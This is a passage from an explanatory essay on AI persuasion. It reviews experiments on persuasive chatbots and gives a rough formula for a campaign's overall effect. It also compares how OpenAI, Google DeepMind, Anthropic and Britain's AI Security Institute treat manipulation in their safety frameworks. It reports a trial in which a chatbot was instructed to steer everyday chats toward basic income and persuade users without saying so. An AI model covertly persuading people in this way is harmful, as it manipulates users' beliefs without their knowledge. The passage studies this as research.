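Most of these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. Real campaigns have to find people who will talk to them, and the trial of hidden persuasion shows how hard this can be. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised the subject with only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% still never encountered an argument about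 basic income.

Limited contact only partly explains the small effect. Even among people who did receive the chatbot's side of the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than several minutes of argument.

The effects also fade. By the debater study's follow-up, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The models also raised much more money for charity on the day than professional canvassers did, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

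A campaign can make a rough estimate of its overall effect by multiplying three numbers:

average shift = share of voters reached × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts

Suppose the candidate for governor offers a chatbot to two million voters and 1% of them have a long conversation with it. If each moves by 10 points and a third of that lasts until the election, the average shift across all two million is about 0.03 points. If 30% had a long conversation, the average shift would be one point. Getting more voters to talk to the chatbot would therefore raise the average far more than making it slightly more convincing.

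The formula leaves out repeated conversations, which might add to the effect or bore people. It also assumes that everyone who talks to the chatbot is equally easy to persuade, although people who choose to discuss politics may have firmer views. Still, a small shift can decide a close election, and campaigns can target undecided voters. The experiments show what persuasive models can do with a willing audience, but not that chatbots will move a whole electorate by 10 points.

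The trial of hidden persuasion may also underestimate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, told it to be restrained and studied one topic. Training a model for persuasion or controlling the sources it uses might work better. But even the restrained version had a commercial drawback, because its users rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

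### Persuasion as a risk in itself

Usage policies restrict what customers do with a model, but a developer can also treat the model's ability to persuade as a danger in itself. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, which governs how the company tests models for severe risks, included persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. Its highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

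In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version covers a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe harm is one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, its limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

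OpenAI did not explain which criteria persuasion failed. The experiments suggest that persuasion is measurable, and a model that beats champion debaters in seconds is arguably new. The severity criterion is harder to meet, because the harm from a manipulated election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. That is a reason to leave persuasion out of a framework for catastrophes, but the harm may still be large.

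The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unconvincing and replied that the company is not excused from acting just because society needs to act too. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be moving persuasion into its existing rules on development and use. Those rules leave a gap around honest mass persuasion. The Model Spec concentrates on targeted messages, investigators usually look for deception, and the limits on campaigning cover only some of the remaining cases.

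OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, as a systemic risk. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but none for manipulation, so no particular score on a persuasion test would stop a release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

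Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets a critical level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. Anthropic's tests of whether a model can run an influence operation measure its ability to plan posts and manage accounts, not its ability to convince a reader. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on all three of the Hackenburg studies, has measured changes in opinion, donations and petition signing.

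Velez and colleagues argue that future tests should also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. AI companies are best placed to do this because they have access to the conversations. Anthropic's counts of political conversations before the midterms are a start, but no one can tell from a count of topics whether Claude's answers changed anyone's mind.
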